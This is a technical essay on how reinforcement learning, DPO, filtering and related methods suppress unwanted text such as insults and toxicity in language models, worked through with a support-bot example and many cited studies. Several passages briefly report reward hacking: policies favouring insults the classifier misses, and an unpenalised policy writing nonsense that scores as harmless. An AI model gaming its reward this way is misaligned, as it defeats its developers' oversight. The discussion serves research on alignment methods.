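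These rewards add up to −0.60, the negative of the whole reply's toxicity. So when later rewards count as much as earlier ones, scoring by sentence changes only how the total is divided among the sentences. The aim is the same, so any improvement comes from a clearer training signal.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2, using openings of web texts that tend to lead to toxic continuations. They sampled four continuations of each prompt and recorded the worst toxicity score. This score averaged 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after PPO with a single reward per text, and 0.081 with a reward per sentence. Perplexity, where lower means more fluent, was 9.58 for the original, 11.75 with the single reward and 9.77 with sentence rewards. With sentence rewards, toxicity also fell in fewer training steps, though each sample needed more calls to the classifier. Perspective supplied both the reward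 and the test score, so some of the fall may reflect how Perspective scores text rather than a real drop in toxicity. This applies to both versions of PPO and doesn't explain the difference between them.

### The ideal policy under a KL penalty

Given the scores, there is an exact answer to how far RL would push an output down if training worked perfectly. Leaving out the prompt, the quantity that training maximises is

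J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible replies. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two terms in the bracket combine into a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing by its total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), makes it one:

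π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this gives J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves this. Maximising a reward with a KL penalty therefore amounts to imitating a distribution defined implicitly by the reward and β.

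Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief about what to write, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the updated belief. Each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

For the support bot, suppose first that the polite, curt and sarcastic replies all have the same score and that the insult scores lower by a gap Δ. The odds of an insult are 1 to 99 before training. To bring insults down to one in a million, the odds must fall to 1 to 999,999, which is a factor of about 10,100. So exp(Δ/β) must equal 10,100, which gives

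Δ = β × log 10,100 ≈ 9.2β

Each further tenfold reduction needs the reward gap to grow by another 2.3β. A reward of one minus Perspective's score allows a gap of at most 1, so the insult's probability can fall to one in a million only if β is about 0.11 or less. A reward model whose annotators chose correctly 99 times in 100 has a gap of about 4.6, and reaches the same probability if β is 0.5 or less. Both figures assume that the scorer gives every wording of the insult the same low score. A wording that it wrongly scores as polite stays as likely as before or becomes more likely.

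In the earlier table, the polite reply scored 1.0, the curt one 0.5, the sarcastic one 0 and the insult −1.0. The ideal policy for those scores is as follows.

| β | Polite | Curt | Sarcastic | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1 in 600 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 1 in 1.4 million |
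| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.00001 | 1 in 29 billion |

The insult's probability never reaches zero, because exp(r/β) is positive for any finite score and any β above zero. One in 1.4 million is still about seven insults in every ten million rude messages. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that the network's softmax function also never outputs an exact zero, so no fine-tuning method, including PPO and DPO, can completely eliminate a text that the original model could produce.

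Real training runs also stop short of π*. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The reward was 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one. In one run they used GRPO with a β of 0.1, which they considered a strong penalty. By the formula, the odds of a wrong proof should fall by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, so if the original model solved a problem once in a hundred attempts, the ideal policy would solve it nearly every time. After 200 training steps, the actual policy had improved on fewer problems than one trained with no penalty. Insults that the policy hardly ever samples are harder still to suppress, because RL learns only from what it samples.

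### What a smaller β costs

In the table, lowering β to 0.2 suppresses the insults but also cuts curt replies from 30% to 4%, though the company never objected to curtness. The KL divergence from the reference model is then about 0.37. If the bot simply stopped insulting people and kept its other replies in the proportions 60:30:9, the divergence would be 0.01. Nearly all of the change that a small β permits is therefore unrelated to insults.

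A better remedy is to widen the score gap for insults alone. With β left at 1, lowering the insult's score from −1 to −8.4 reduces its probability to one in a million and leaves the other replies close to their proportions in the table's second row. But an ordinary preference model will rarely give such a low score, because annotators would have to choose the polite reply more than 9,999 times in 10,000. Safe RLHF can widen the gap in another way. For a fixed λ, its ideal policy is proportional to π_ref × exp((R − λC)/β), so raising λ widens the gap between harmful and harmless replies without changing the helpfulness scores.

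With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply. Korbak, Perez and Buckley stress that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly and the policy explored every possible text, because any probability on the second-best reply would lower the expected reward.

Experiments show milder versions of this. When Kruszewski and colleagues ran GRPO without a penalty, it raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt. But the original model overtook the trained one once each had about 16 attempts, because the trained model kept repeating the same approach. On one problem it wrote 16 identical proofs. A KL penalty doesn't always prevent this. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) trained GPT-2 with a KL-penalised version of PPO to write very positive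 text. In a batch of 10,000 samples, one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism appeared 4,418 times. Some repetition may be tolerable in a support bot, since each customer reads only one reply, but this much would make a story-writing program useless.

Variety can also fall when the reward has no preference among the surviving replies. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that an ideal RL step multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded replies by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. Real steps are noisy because they use a limited number of samples. The paper studies training in which every sample earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. It proves that, under a condition on the shape of the updates, the expected variety of the output falls even though the parameters don't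 change on average. For example, if a policy gives two replies a probability of 0.5 each, noise is equally likely to move them to 0.6 and 0.4 or to 0.4 and 0.6, and both results are less varied than the original.

In *MaD-RL*, a paper from Meta, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) report a possible example of this. They first taught a 4-billion-parameter model to write mathematical solutions in five languages about equally often. RL that rewarded only correct answers then concentrated the output in Chinese for one set of problems and in Spanish for another, despite a KL penalty. Differences in accuracy between the languages could also have contributed.

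Huang and colleagues propose penalising only changes in the mix of correct answers, which leaves the policy free to move away from wrong ones. For the bot, the penalty would apply to changes in the ratio of polite to curt replies but, unlike the ordinary KL penalty, not to the loss of insults.

### A target that gives banned text zero probability

Developers can also start by writing down the distribution they want. Korbak, Perez and Buckley give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. The natural target for it is

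p(y) = π_ref(y) × b(y) / Z

where b(y) is 1 for an acceptable text and 0 for a banned one, and Z is the share of the original model's output that is acceptable. For the bot, Z is 0.99, and the target has the same proportions that filtering the log would give. It needs no log, however, only the original model and a rule.

Khalifa and colleagues built their method on such targets and showed that each target is the distribution closest to the original model among those that obey the rule. Their method also handles requirements on a model's outputs as a whole, such as "half of all biographies should be about women", which a reward for individual texts cannot express. A company could use it to limit curt replies to at most one in ten.

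Kruszewski and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 1 for acceptable text and 0 for banned text, the soft target π* approaches p as β shrinks to zero. But RL with β set to exactly zero isn't guaranteed to produce p, because without the penalty any policy that produces only acceptable replies earns full reward, including one that always produces the same sentence.

Fitting a model to p takes a different update. The original model and the rule together can give any text a weight, P(y) = π_ref(y) × b(y), but they offer no direct way to sample from the target. Distributional policy gradients, the algorithm that Khalifa and colleagues adapted, draw samples from a model that can generate text and correct for the difference. In the version by Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, when the samples come from the current policy, the update is

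change in θ ∝ (P(y)/π_θ(y) − Z) × ∇ log π_θ(y)

This has the form of the basic policy gradient, with P(y)/π_θ(y) in place of the reward and Z as the baseline. At the start, when the policy equals the reference model, an acceptable reply gets a weight of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and an insult gets 0 − 0.99 = −0.99, which pushes it down strongly. Without the baseline, a sampled insult would have no effect, and insults would decline only as other replies rose. If training overshoots and polite replies reach a probability of 0.90, their weight becomes 0.60/0.90 − 0.99, or about −0.32, so the next polite sample makes polite replies less likely. An ordinary reward would keep pushing polite replies up as long as they scored above average.

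The algorithm minimises the "forward" divergence, KL(p ‖ π), whereas RL with a KL penalty minimises the "reverse" divergence, KL(π ‖ π*). The direction matters a lot for suppression because forward divergence is large when the policy gives too little probability to something the target contains, and banned text raises it only by taking probability from other text. If a fraction ε of the bot's replies are still insults and its other replies are in the right proportions, the forward divergence is −log(1 − ε), which is about 0.01 when ε is 1 in 100. Cutting insults from 1 in 100 to one in a million lowers the divergence by only about 0.01, so a slight error in the ratio of polite to curt replies can have a larger effect on it.

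Reverse divergence, by contrast, is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a text that the target rules out, which a softmax always does. Kulkarni and colleagues set a target of zero for two of their five languages, so they had to replace the zeros with a small positive number to train with reverse divergence. This again permits a small amount of text in those languages, but the developers now choose the permitted rate directly instead of through a reward gap and β.

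Kruszewski and colleagues built a family of objectives that runs from one divergence to the other. Near the forward end, the model proved the widest range of problems when given 256 attempts at each. Near the reverse end, it was right most often on the first attempt, about level with ordinary RL. They note that a model trained near the forward end follows the checker less strictly, which does little harm in theorem proving but could be more worrying when the aim is to enforce a policy on behaviour. A company that wants to remove insults therefore has reason to prefer the reverse end.

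The measured results are consistent with this. Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 experiments in which GPT-2's output had to contain a certain word, cover a topic or satisfy a classifier. Their method stayed closer to the target, produced more varied text and trained more stably than KL-penalised PPO. PPO met the requirement slightly more often, but neither method met it every time. In a further test, a model that wrote biographies was trained to write only about scientists. The share of its texts that were about scientists rose from 1.2% to 74.7%, so about a quarter still broke the rule. All these tests required something to be present, and starting from 1.2% is much harder than removing an insult that is absent 99% of the time. They do show that a model can still produce text that breaks a requirement even when its training target gives such text zero probability.

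Kim and colleagues prove that more training cannot always fix this. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find), there are models and rules for which no practical token-by-token generator matches the target exactly. Even banning a single word is awkward. Deleting the word from the list of possible next tokens eliminates it, which fine-tuning cannot do, but distorts the rest of the text. For example, if the bot has already written "You are an" and the banned word "idiot" was by far the most likely next word, blocking it forces an odd continuation. A bot that matched the target would have been less likely to begin the sentence that way.

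Their solution adds a program that checks each reply against the rule and has the model try again if the reply fails. Training reduces the number of retries. When every text had to contain the word "amazing", training raised the model's success rate from about 0.23% to 41.6%. The bot would need only about one extra reply per hundred, since 99 of its 100 replies pass without any training. The check guarantees only that replies pass the program's test, so an insult that the program misses still reaches the customer.

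## Why would a reward model and RL give more control?

Filtering, unlikelihood training and DPO can all make an insult less likely, so the case for RL depends on advantages they lack. Supporters of RL cite four: it gives a model feedback on what is wrong with its own output, scores whole texts, needs no hand-made negative examples, and doesn't train the model to assert facts it hasn't learned. These are all real benefits, but likelihood training can be adapted to provide much of each.

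### Feedback on the model's own output

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argues from learning theory that a learner that sees only correct examples depends on a teacher to choose them well. A careless teacher may leave out the cases that would expose a wrong idea. Suppose every polite reply in the support bot's log answers a message that contains an order number. The bot could learn to be polite only when it sees a number, and more training on the same log wouldn't correct it. If the bot instead writes its own replies to all kinds of messages and a judge scores them, its impolite replies to messages without a number soon get low scores.

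This benefit might come from RL specifically, or from any method in which a judge evaluates the model's own output. Working through one exact update helps to separate these possibilities. In this example, each of the bot's four replies has its own logit. Raising a reply's log-probability pushes its logit up by one minus its probability, and pushes each of the other logits down by the probability of the corresponding reply. Imitating a polite reply therefore pushes the insult's logit down by 0.01. The table gives the average push under five methods, starting from the usual probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01.

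| Method | Polite | Curt | Sarcastic | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered likelihood on own samples | +0.0061 | +0.0030 | +0.0009 | −0.0100 |
| Unlikelihood on the insult | +0.0061 | +0.0030 | +0.0009 | −0.0100 |
| Policy gradient, −1 for an insult, 0 otherwise | +0.0060 | +0.0030 | +0.0009 | −0.0099 |
| Gradient ascent on a stored insult | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Policy gradient, graded scores | +0.156 | −0.072 | −0.067 | −0.017 |

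Filtered likelihood here means that the bot writes replies, a judge discards the insults, and training raises the log-probability of the rest. Suppose 1 reply in 100 is an insult, and a policy gradient uses a reward of −1 for an insult and 0 otherwise. The other 99 replies change nothing, and the insult pushes its own logit by −0.99, which averages to −0.0099 per reply. Filtering and unlikelihood push the logit in the same direction by almost the same average amount. Gradient ascent also lowers it, but 100 times as hard as the policy gradient, because it trains on an insult from a stored list at every step instead of only when the bot produces one.

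For filtering and the policy gradient, the match holds in any network. Let P be the total probability of acceptable replies. Averaging ∇ log π over the acceptable samples gives

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) / P = ∇P / P

where the sum runs over acceptable replies. The yes-or-no policy gradient is ∇P. The two differ only by the factor P, here 0.99, which changes the size of the step and not its direction. With fresh samples and a yes-or-no judge, then, imitating whatever passes is RL in all but name. Goldberg in fact counts any method with an external scoring function as RL. Whatever a reward model and RL add beyond this must come from graded scores, from how fresh the samples are, or from a judge that generalises better than the text generator.

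Graded scores do change the direction. The last row of the table uses the earlier scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −1.0. The push on the insult nearly doubles, but it is only about a ninth of the total downward push. The rest is on curt and sarcastic replies, which the company may not mind. Grading is more useful for setting priorities. If a threat scores −10 and a mild insult −1, each sampled threat pushes the policy roughly ten times as hard, whereas a filter treats them alike.

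Fresh samples matter because a model trained to avoid one insult may start producing another that no stored data set contains. Much of Quark's success in reducing toxicity depended on them. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested the effect of fresh samples using counting problems whose answers a program can check. One copy of a 4-billion-parameter model was trained by GRPO, with new samples at each of 300 steps, and another by filtered likelihood on correct answers that the original model had generated once, at the start. GRPO scored 77.8% on the test problems. Filtered likelihood scored 66.9%, no better than the original model's 67.3%, even though it was the only method whose settings were tuned, over 27 runs.

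When Chaudhry refreshed the filtered samples in three rounds, accuracy rose to 70.1%, which recovered about 30% of the gap. The other 70% may have come from GRPO refreshing its samples 100 times as often, learning from wrong answers as well as right ones, or scaling each score by the spread within its group, but the experiment doesn't separate these possible causes. Training suppressed wrong answers substantially but not completely. They made up 57.5% of the original model's samples, 46% to 49% after a single round of filtered training, and 23% to 30% after GRPO.

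*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) attributes more of the benefit to fresh samples. Training with a plain likelihood loss quickly shortened a model's reasoning without making it less accurate when the data always came from the current model. When the model instead trained for seven rounds, each a full pass over a fixed data set, its reasoning shortened only modestly and its performance dropped substantially. Fresh samples therefore help a lot in some tasks, and a developer can get that benefit without a policy gradient.

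However, a single update is a poor guide to a whole training run, because each update changes the model that the next one acts on. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tracked the effects of updates over entire runs. They used the final model's replies to held-out prompts to represent the outcome of training. At each checkpoint, they split the update into a positive part, which raises the probability of some text, and a negative part, which lowers it. They then used the gradients to estimate whether each part made the final replies more or less likely.

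In NPO, which only lowers the probability of text, the negative part steadily moved the model towards its final replies. In DPO, the positive part did this on prompts like those used in training. On a related but different set of prompts, the positive part did it at first and the negative part later. In PPO and GRPO, the negative part moved the model away from its final replies throughout and roughly cancelled the positive part. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that, in RL, lowering the probability of poor samples keeps the policy trying alternatives.

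If they are right, negative feedback in RL does not point the model towards a particular better answer. But they measured movement towards final replies, not how often bad replies occurred, so they did not show how well the negative part suppresses what it targets. A push away from the final replies is not necessarily harmful either. Removing the negative part early in DPO training, when it was pushing that way, lowered the model's win rate. The researchers also got better results from DPO, PPO and GRPO by varying the weight of the negative part. Some of their schedules for the RL methods weakened it and others strengthened it, so more negative feedback is not always better.

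### Whole texts and ready-made negatives

Some faults exist only in the text as a whole. Suppose the bot writes, "Thank you for your patience. Your parcel has been nearly there for three weeks. How exciting!" Each sentence could appear in a friendly reply, but together they mock the customer. An unlikelihood loss would have to penalise particular tokens, though none of them is wrong on its own. A reward model takes the complete reply as input and can give it a low score.

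Scoring a whole text gives a vaguer signal, which is why Wu and colleagues rewarded each sentence separately. Goldberg lists this vagueness among the reasons RL is harder than supervised training. Methods other than RL can also use whole-text scores. A filter can use the same score to discard a mocking reply, and Quark can use it to label the reply as bad.

A related argument is that likelihood training penalizes a model for departing from the demonstrated wording, even though many other wordings are just as good. Goldberg finds this intuitive but unconvincing, because supervised training works well in practice.

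RL also spares the company from writing insults for the bot to avoid, since the policy produces its own. Annotators still have to label examples so that the reward model can learn what an insult is. If they compare 10,000 random pairs of the bot's replies, and one reply in 100 is an insult, about 199 pairs will contain at least one. That may well be enough to train the reward model, which can then score millions of new replies without further human work. But the company would save just as much human work if it used the same reward model to filter the bot's samples instead of using RL.

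### Demonstrations that teach guessing

Goldberg gives the most weight to a different argument, which he credits to John Schulman, who led the development of ChatGPT. Schulman presented it in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The argument concerns questions that a model must answer from its stored knowledge. If that knowledge includes the demonstrated answer, supervised training teaches the model to use it. If not, the same training rewards the model for giving an answer its knowledge doesn't support. Developers can't tell which case applies because they can't see what knowledge the model has stored.

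The support bot has a version of this problem. A customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and the human agent in the log, who could see the tracking page, answered "Friday". Training on this reply teaches the bot to name a day even though it can't see the page.

A reward can score a wrong guess below an admission of ignorance. Suppose a correct day scores +1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong day scores −3. If the bot is right with probability q, a guess scores q − 3(1 − q) on average, which is above zero only when q is more than 0.75, so the ideal policy guesses only when it is at least that confident. Goldberg recommends rewards of roughly this shape but warns that they are hard to get right. RL can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, so some supervised training may have to come first.

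The early evidence seemed to support Schulman. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied how many fine-tuning examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned these facts slowly, and as it did, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect and then tested its cause. After they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of known and new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points. To find out whether the model was learning to guess, they taught it facts about invented places, some with city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds of place were equally unknown to the model, so both should encourage guessing equally.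 With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had city-like names, and by at most 4 when they had codes. The likelier cause is interference, in which learning that Bergadena is in Greece disturbs what the model has stored about similar names, such as Milan.

Kaplan and colleagues kept to supervised training but added a KL penalty for moving away from an earlier snapshot of the model, which reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2. This weakens the claim that only RL can solve the problem. It doesn't refute Schulman, because the model had previously answered every test question correctly. The bot could never answer the parcel question, and a model might become more likely to guess at such questions without forgetting anything.

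*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to that case. It found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the answers it was trained to give to such questions, so a model trained to answer them with "I don't know" learns to do so. Developers can find the unfamiliar questions by asking the model each question several times and checking its answers. This again requires the model's own samples and a judge, but not RL.

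But a reader commenting on Goldberg's note pointed out that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT experiments, the supervised models made things up less often than the RL models. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model. Either way, the parcel example shows a weakness of imitation, but the evidence doesn't establish that RL is needed to fix it.

### When RL and likelihood training coincide

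A deeper objection to the whole case for RL is that DPO can train the policy directly on the same human preferences the reward model learns from. Going through a reward model can lose information about those preferences but can't add any, and sampling from the policy can't add any either. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the two methods produce exactly the same policy.

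The simplest version leaves out the reference model. Likelihood training on pairs looks for the policy that maximises

Σ log σ( log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) )

and reward modelling looks for the scores that maximise

Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Fitting the reward model and likelihood training are the same problem, with r in place of log π. If the reward model can represent exactly those scores that are the log-probabilities of some policy the network can represent, the best reward model r̂ equals log π̂, where π̂ is the best policy from likelihood training. RL then maximises the average of r̂ plus the policy's entropy, a bonus for variety that stands in for the KL penalty. The solution is proportional to exp(r̂) = exp(log π̂) = π̂, so RL produces the same policy as likelihood training.

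Suppose the support bot's annotators prefer the polite reply to the insult 99 times in 100. Likelihood training makes the polite reply 99 times as probable as the insult. The reward model learns a reward gap of log 99 between the two replies, so RL with the entropy bonus also makes the polite reply exp(log 99) = 99 times as probable.

The proof assumes that both kinds of model can express the same set of scores, that both searches find the best solution, and, for simplicity, that there is only one. A second version restores the reference model and shows that RL matches DPO, provided the network can represent the ideal policies. Real training doesn't meet these conditions exactly, but a reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so equal expressive power is a plausible assumption.

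Swamy and colleagues also prove that the simplest form of SPIN has the same average update as SFT. SPIN treats a human demonstration as the preferred reply and the model's own sample as the rejected one. In the four-reply example, pushing down every reply the bot samples moves the insult's logit by −0.99 in 1% of cases and by +0.01 in the other 99%, which averages to zero. Negative feedback on a model's own samples therefore has no effect on average unless a judge distinguishes good samples from bad ones.

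### Why RL wins anyway

In practice the two methods give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. They trained one group of models with DPO directly on those comparisons. For the "online" group, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same model. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and they ran DPO on new pairs made from the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. Every other setting was the same.

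Online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the comparisons. An online round also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, with no new human data. Both groups used the DPO loss, so the gain came from having a separate judge score the policy's own samples, not from a policy-gradient formula.

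Swamy and colleagues find several natural-seeming explanations insufficient. The value of fresh samples in themselves is not enough, because here their labels came from a reward model that was trained only on the original comparisons, and the policy produced them in a single batch. Nor is it enough that DPO might fail to keep the policy near its reference model, since both groups had the same penalty. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online round barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples make it easier to find a good policy. An online round also still helped when every training pair came from one policy, so the benefit does not depend on reward models making better use of varied data.

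Reward models may also judge unfamiliar text better than policies do, and the experiments supported this. But the reward models were already more accurate on familiar text, and that difference also needs an explanation.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging is easier to learn than generating. In their analogy, it is easier to check that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to work out which way to turn at every point. Similarly, a reward model only has to score a finished summary, whereas a policy has to judge, for each possible next word, how good the summaries that could follow it will be. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will come closer to what people want than DPO does on the same data. RL then has to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all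 possible policies.

Two further experiments removed the difference in difficulty, and the advantage of online training disappeared. In one, summaries had to be two words long, which left almost nothing to plan, and an online round raised the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary also appear, in the same order, in a reference summary. A judge would need the reference summary to predict this score exactly, and a policy that had it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement, although another pass of ordinary DPO gave a small one, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

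Judging also appeared to be the simpler task for normal summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many samples about as well as one the same size as the policy. These results make a good case for this explanation, but Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against it than against the others.

### Is judging really easier to learn?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. A policy trained with DPO can also be used as a judge, by scoring a text according to how much training has changed its probability. Such judges often do worse than ordinary reward models. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor, so a tiny chance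 remains tiny. This contradicts one suggested reason for the judges' worse performance, that the policy has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

One test of this used a puzzle in which the model must find a closed route through a network that visits every point once. Such a route is easy to check but believed to be hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with a DPO-type loss told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than an ordinary reward model at 98.0%, but it could not produce any correct routes.

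Razin and colleagues instead blame how a policy computes its score. The score depends heavily on the exact tokens, so raising it for one reply may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole reply, which tends to be similar for replies with similar meanings. In tests with six language models, ordinary reward models handled paraphrased and translated replies better than policies did, but the policies did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

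This second account could also explain why the advantage disappeared in the two summarisation tests. A two-word summary leaves little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so sensitivity to tokens would do little harm in either. The experiments don't show which account is right.

The best reason to expect more control from a separate reward model is probably that it can also penalise paraphrases of rejected text, provided it represents the unwanted behaviour well. Suppose one training pair rejects "You're an idiot". DPO may lower the probability of those words but not of "You have the brains of a brick". A reward model that represents both as insults would give both a low score, and RL could then make the second less likely once the bot produced it.

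*Ultra-DPO* (2026) found that a model can also get better at judging replies during training while getting worse at writing them. On a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, a model trained with DPO kept getting better at predicting which of two new replies people preferred, but its own replies improved and then got worse. With GRPO and a reward model, the reward and the quality of the replies both rose throughout the experiment. But when both models were still close to the reference model, the DPO model's replies were better, so a company that wants a small change may gain nothing from RL.

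DPO can also have the advantage. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out what happens when the theorem's assumptions fail, given unlimited data and perfect training. If the reward model can represent people's true preferences but the policy can't represent the ideal behaviour, RL does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the policy can represent the ideal behaviour but the reward model can't represent the preferences, DPO does at least as well as RL. When neither can, the result depends on the details. A company that pairs a large bot with a small reward model could therefore get less control from RL than from DPO.

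Shi and colleagues find that the reward model has an advantage when data is limited and only a few features of a text matter. In their constructed example, the score depends on k of d features, and there are n comparisons. DPO's error is at least of the order of d/n, while the reward model's can be about k log d / n. If 5 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are 1,000 and about 35, so the reward model can need far fewer annotated comparisons. This requires a fitting method that limits the number of features used. A common alternative, which only discourages large weights, reduces the error more slowly, at about the square root of k log d / n.

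### Does this explanation fit unwanted behaviour?

These experiments measured the quality of summaries and replies, or how well models ranked them. None measured how often a model produced text that its developers wanted to eliminate. Whether the explanation also applies to suppressing such text depends on what is wrong with it.

This explanation fits best when a fault takes many words to develop and is obvious at the end, as in the mocking reply about the late parcel. A judge can read the whole reply and see the sarcasm, but the bot has to detect while writing the first sentence that the reply is becoming sarcastic. A one-word insult is more like the two-word summaries, because spotting the word and avoiding it are about equally easy. The explanation therefore gives little reason to prefer RL for such insults, though a reward model may still be better at recognising new wordings.

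The explanation counts against RL when faults are hard to judge. Suppose the bot tells a customer that a refund will take five days. The sentence is polite and clear, and nothing in it shows whether it's true. To check it, the reward model would need the company's refund rules, and a bot with those rules could have stated them. Judging is then no easier than answering, as in the ROUGE-L experiment. A reward model without the rules has to guess, and Kang and colleagues found that reward models do make such errors, which can significantly undermine RL meant to make a model more factual. Giving the reward model the rules would help, but the company could then give them to the bot too.

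## What do direct comparisons show?

If a separate judge gives RL an advantage in suppression, that advantage should appear when researchers train the same model against the same fault with RL and with likelihood training. They have done this for repetition, toxic text, harmful requests and cheating, and RL doesn't always suppress the fault better. The comparisons differ in how much information each method received and in how closely the final test resembled the training reward. If the same classifier supplies the support bot's reward and later counts its insults, the count will omit any insults the classifier misses, which are the ones RL will have favoured.

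### Repetition and toxicity in GPT-2

Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, compared RL with unlikelihood training, which penalises chosen tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. In both methods the model wrote continuations of real passages, so both learned from its own current output, and only the feedback differed. Unlikelihood training pushed down the particular tokens that belonged to a repeated sequence. RL gave each continuation a single reward,

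R = 1 − (share of its four-token sequences that are duplicates)

and made every token in the continuation more or less likely, depending on whether R was above the average for the batch.

When the smaller model always wrote its most probable next token, 5.6% of four-token sequences were duplicates after unlikelihood training and 3.2% after RL. But the results varied a lot over five repeats, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 1.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When the model instead picked at random among the eight most probable tokens, unlikelihood training did better, with 0.8% duplicates against 1.7% for RL. Alternating between the two methods lowered the 0.8% to 0.5%, with almost no change in perplexity.

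The test used the same formula as the reward, which should have favoured RL, but RL alone was not clearly better. The test also didn't use a learned reward model. Repetition suits unlikelihood training unusually well. Lagutin and colleagues recommend RL for faults where the tokens to penalise are harder to identify, and mention toxicity as a possible use.

In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) found a much larger gap. They gave one copy of GPT-2 further likelihood training on non-toxic text. They trained another with PPO, a KL penalty and a reward model that had learned from 1.8 million rated online comments. Each model then wrote 20 short continuations for each of 2,000 toxic prompts. The probability that at least one of the 20 was toxic was 0.70 for the original model, 0.45 after further likelihood training and 0.04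 after RL. On 2,000 non-toxic prompts, the figures were 0.23, 0.14 and 0.005.

These figures are the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 20 attempts, not the rate per text. If all the toxic prompts were equally risky, a probability of 0.70 would mean that 5.8% of single continuations were toxic, and the other two figures would correspond to 3.0% and 0.2%. The true rates are higher because some prompts are riskier than others, but RL still reduces the rate far more than likelihood training does.

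However, the RL copy had advantages besides its training method. During training, it responded to prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, and a judge scored its responses. The other copy was trained only on clean text. Quark, a method from Lu and colleagues that applies a likelihood loss to the model's own scored samples, did slightly better than PPO in their toxicity test. Much of the gap that Faal and colleagues found may therefore come from training on the model's own scored outputs, which is also possible with likelihood training.

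The researchers tested the outputs with Perspective, a different classifier from the reward model. Both were trained on rated online comments, so they could make the same mistakes. The reward also depended little on whether the text made sense. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, the policy produced harmless nonsense, such as one fragment of a word repeated to the end of the text. With the penalty, perplexity stayed close to the original model's on prompts about gender and ethnicity, but rose from 71 to 95 on prompts about religion. Further likelihood training raised perplexity on the religion prompts only to 77.

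### Examples of what to say instead

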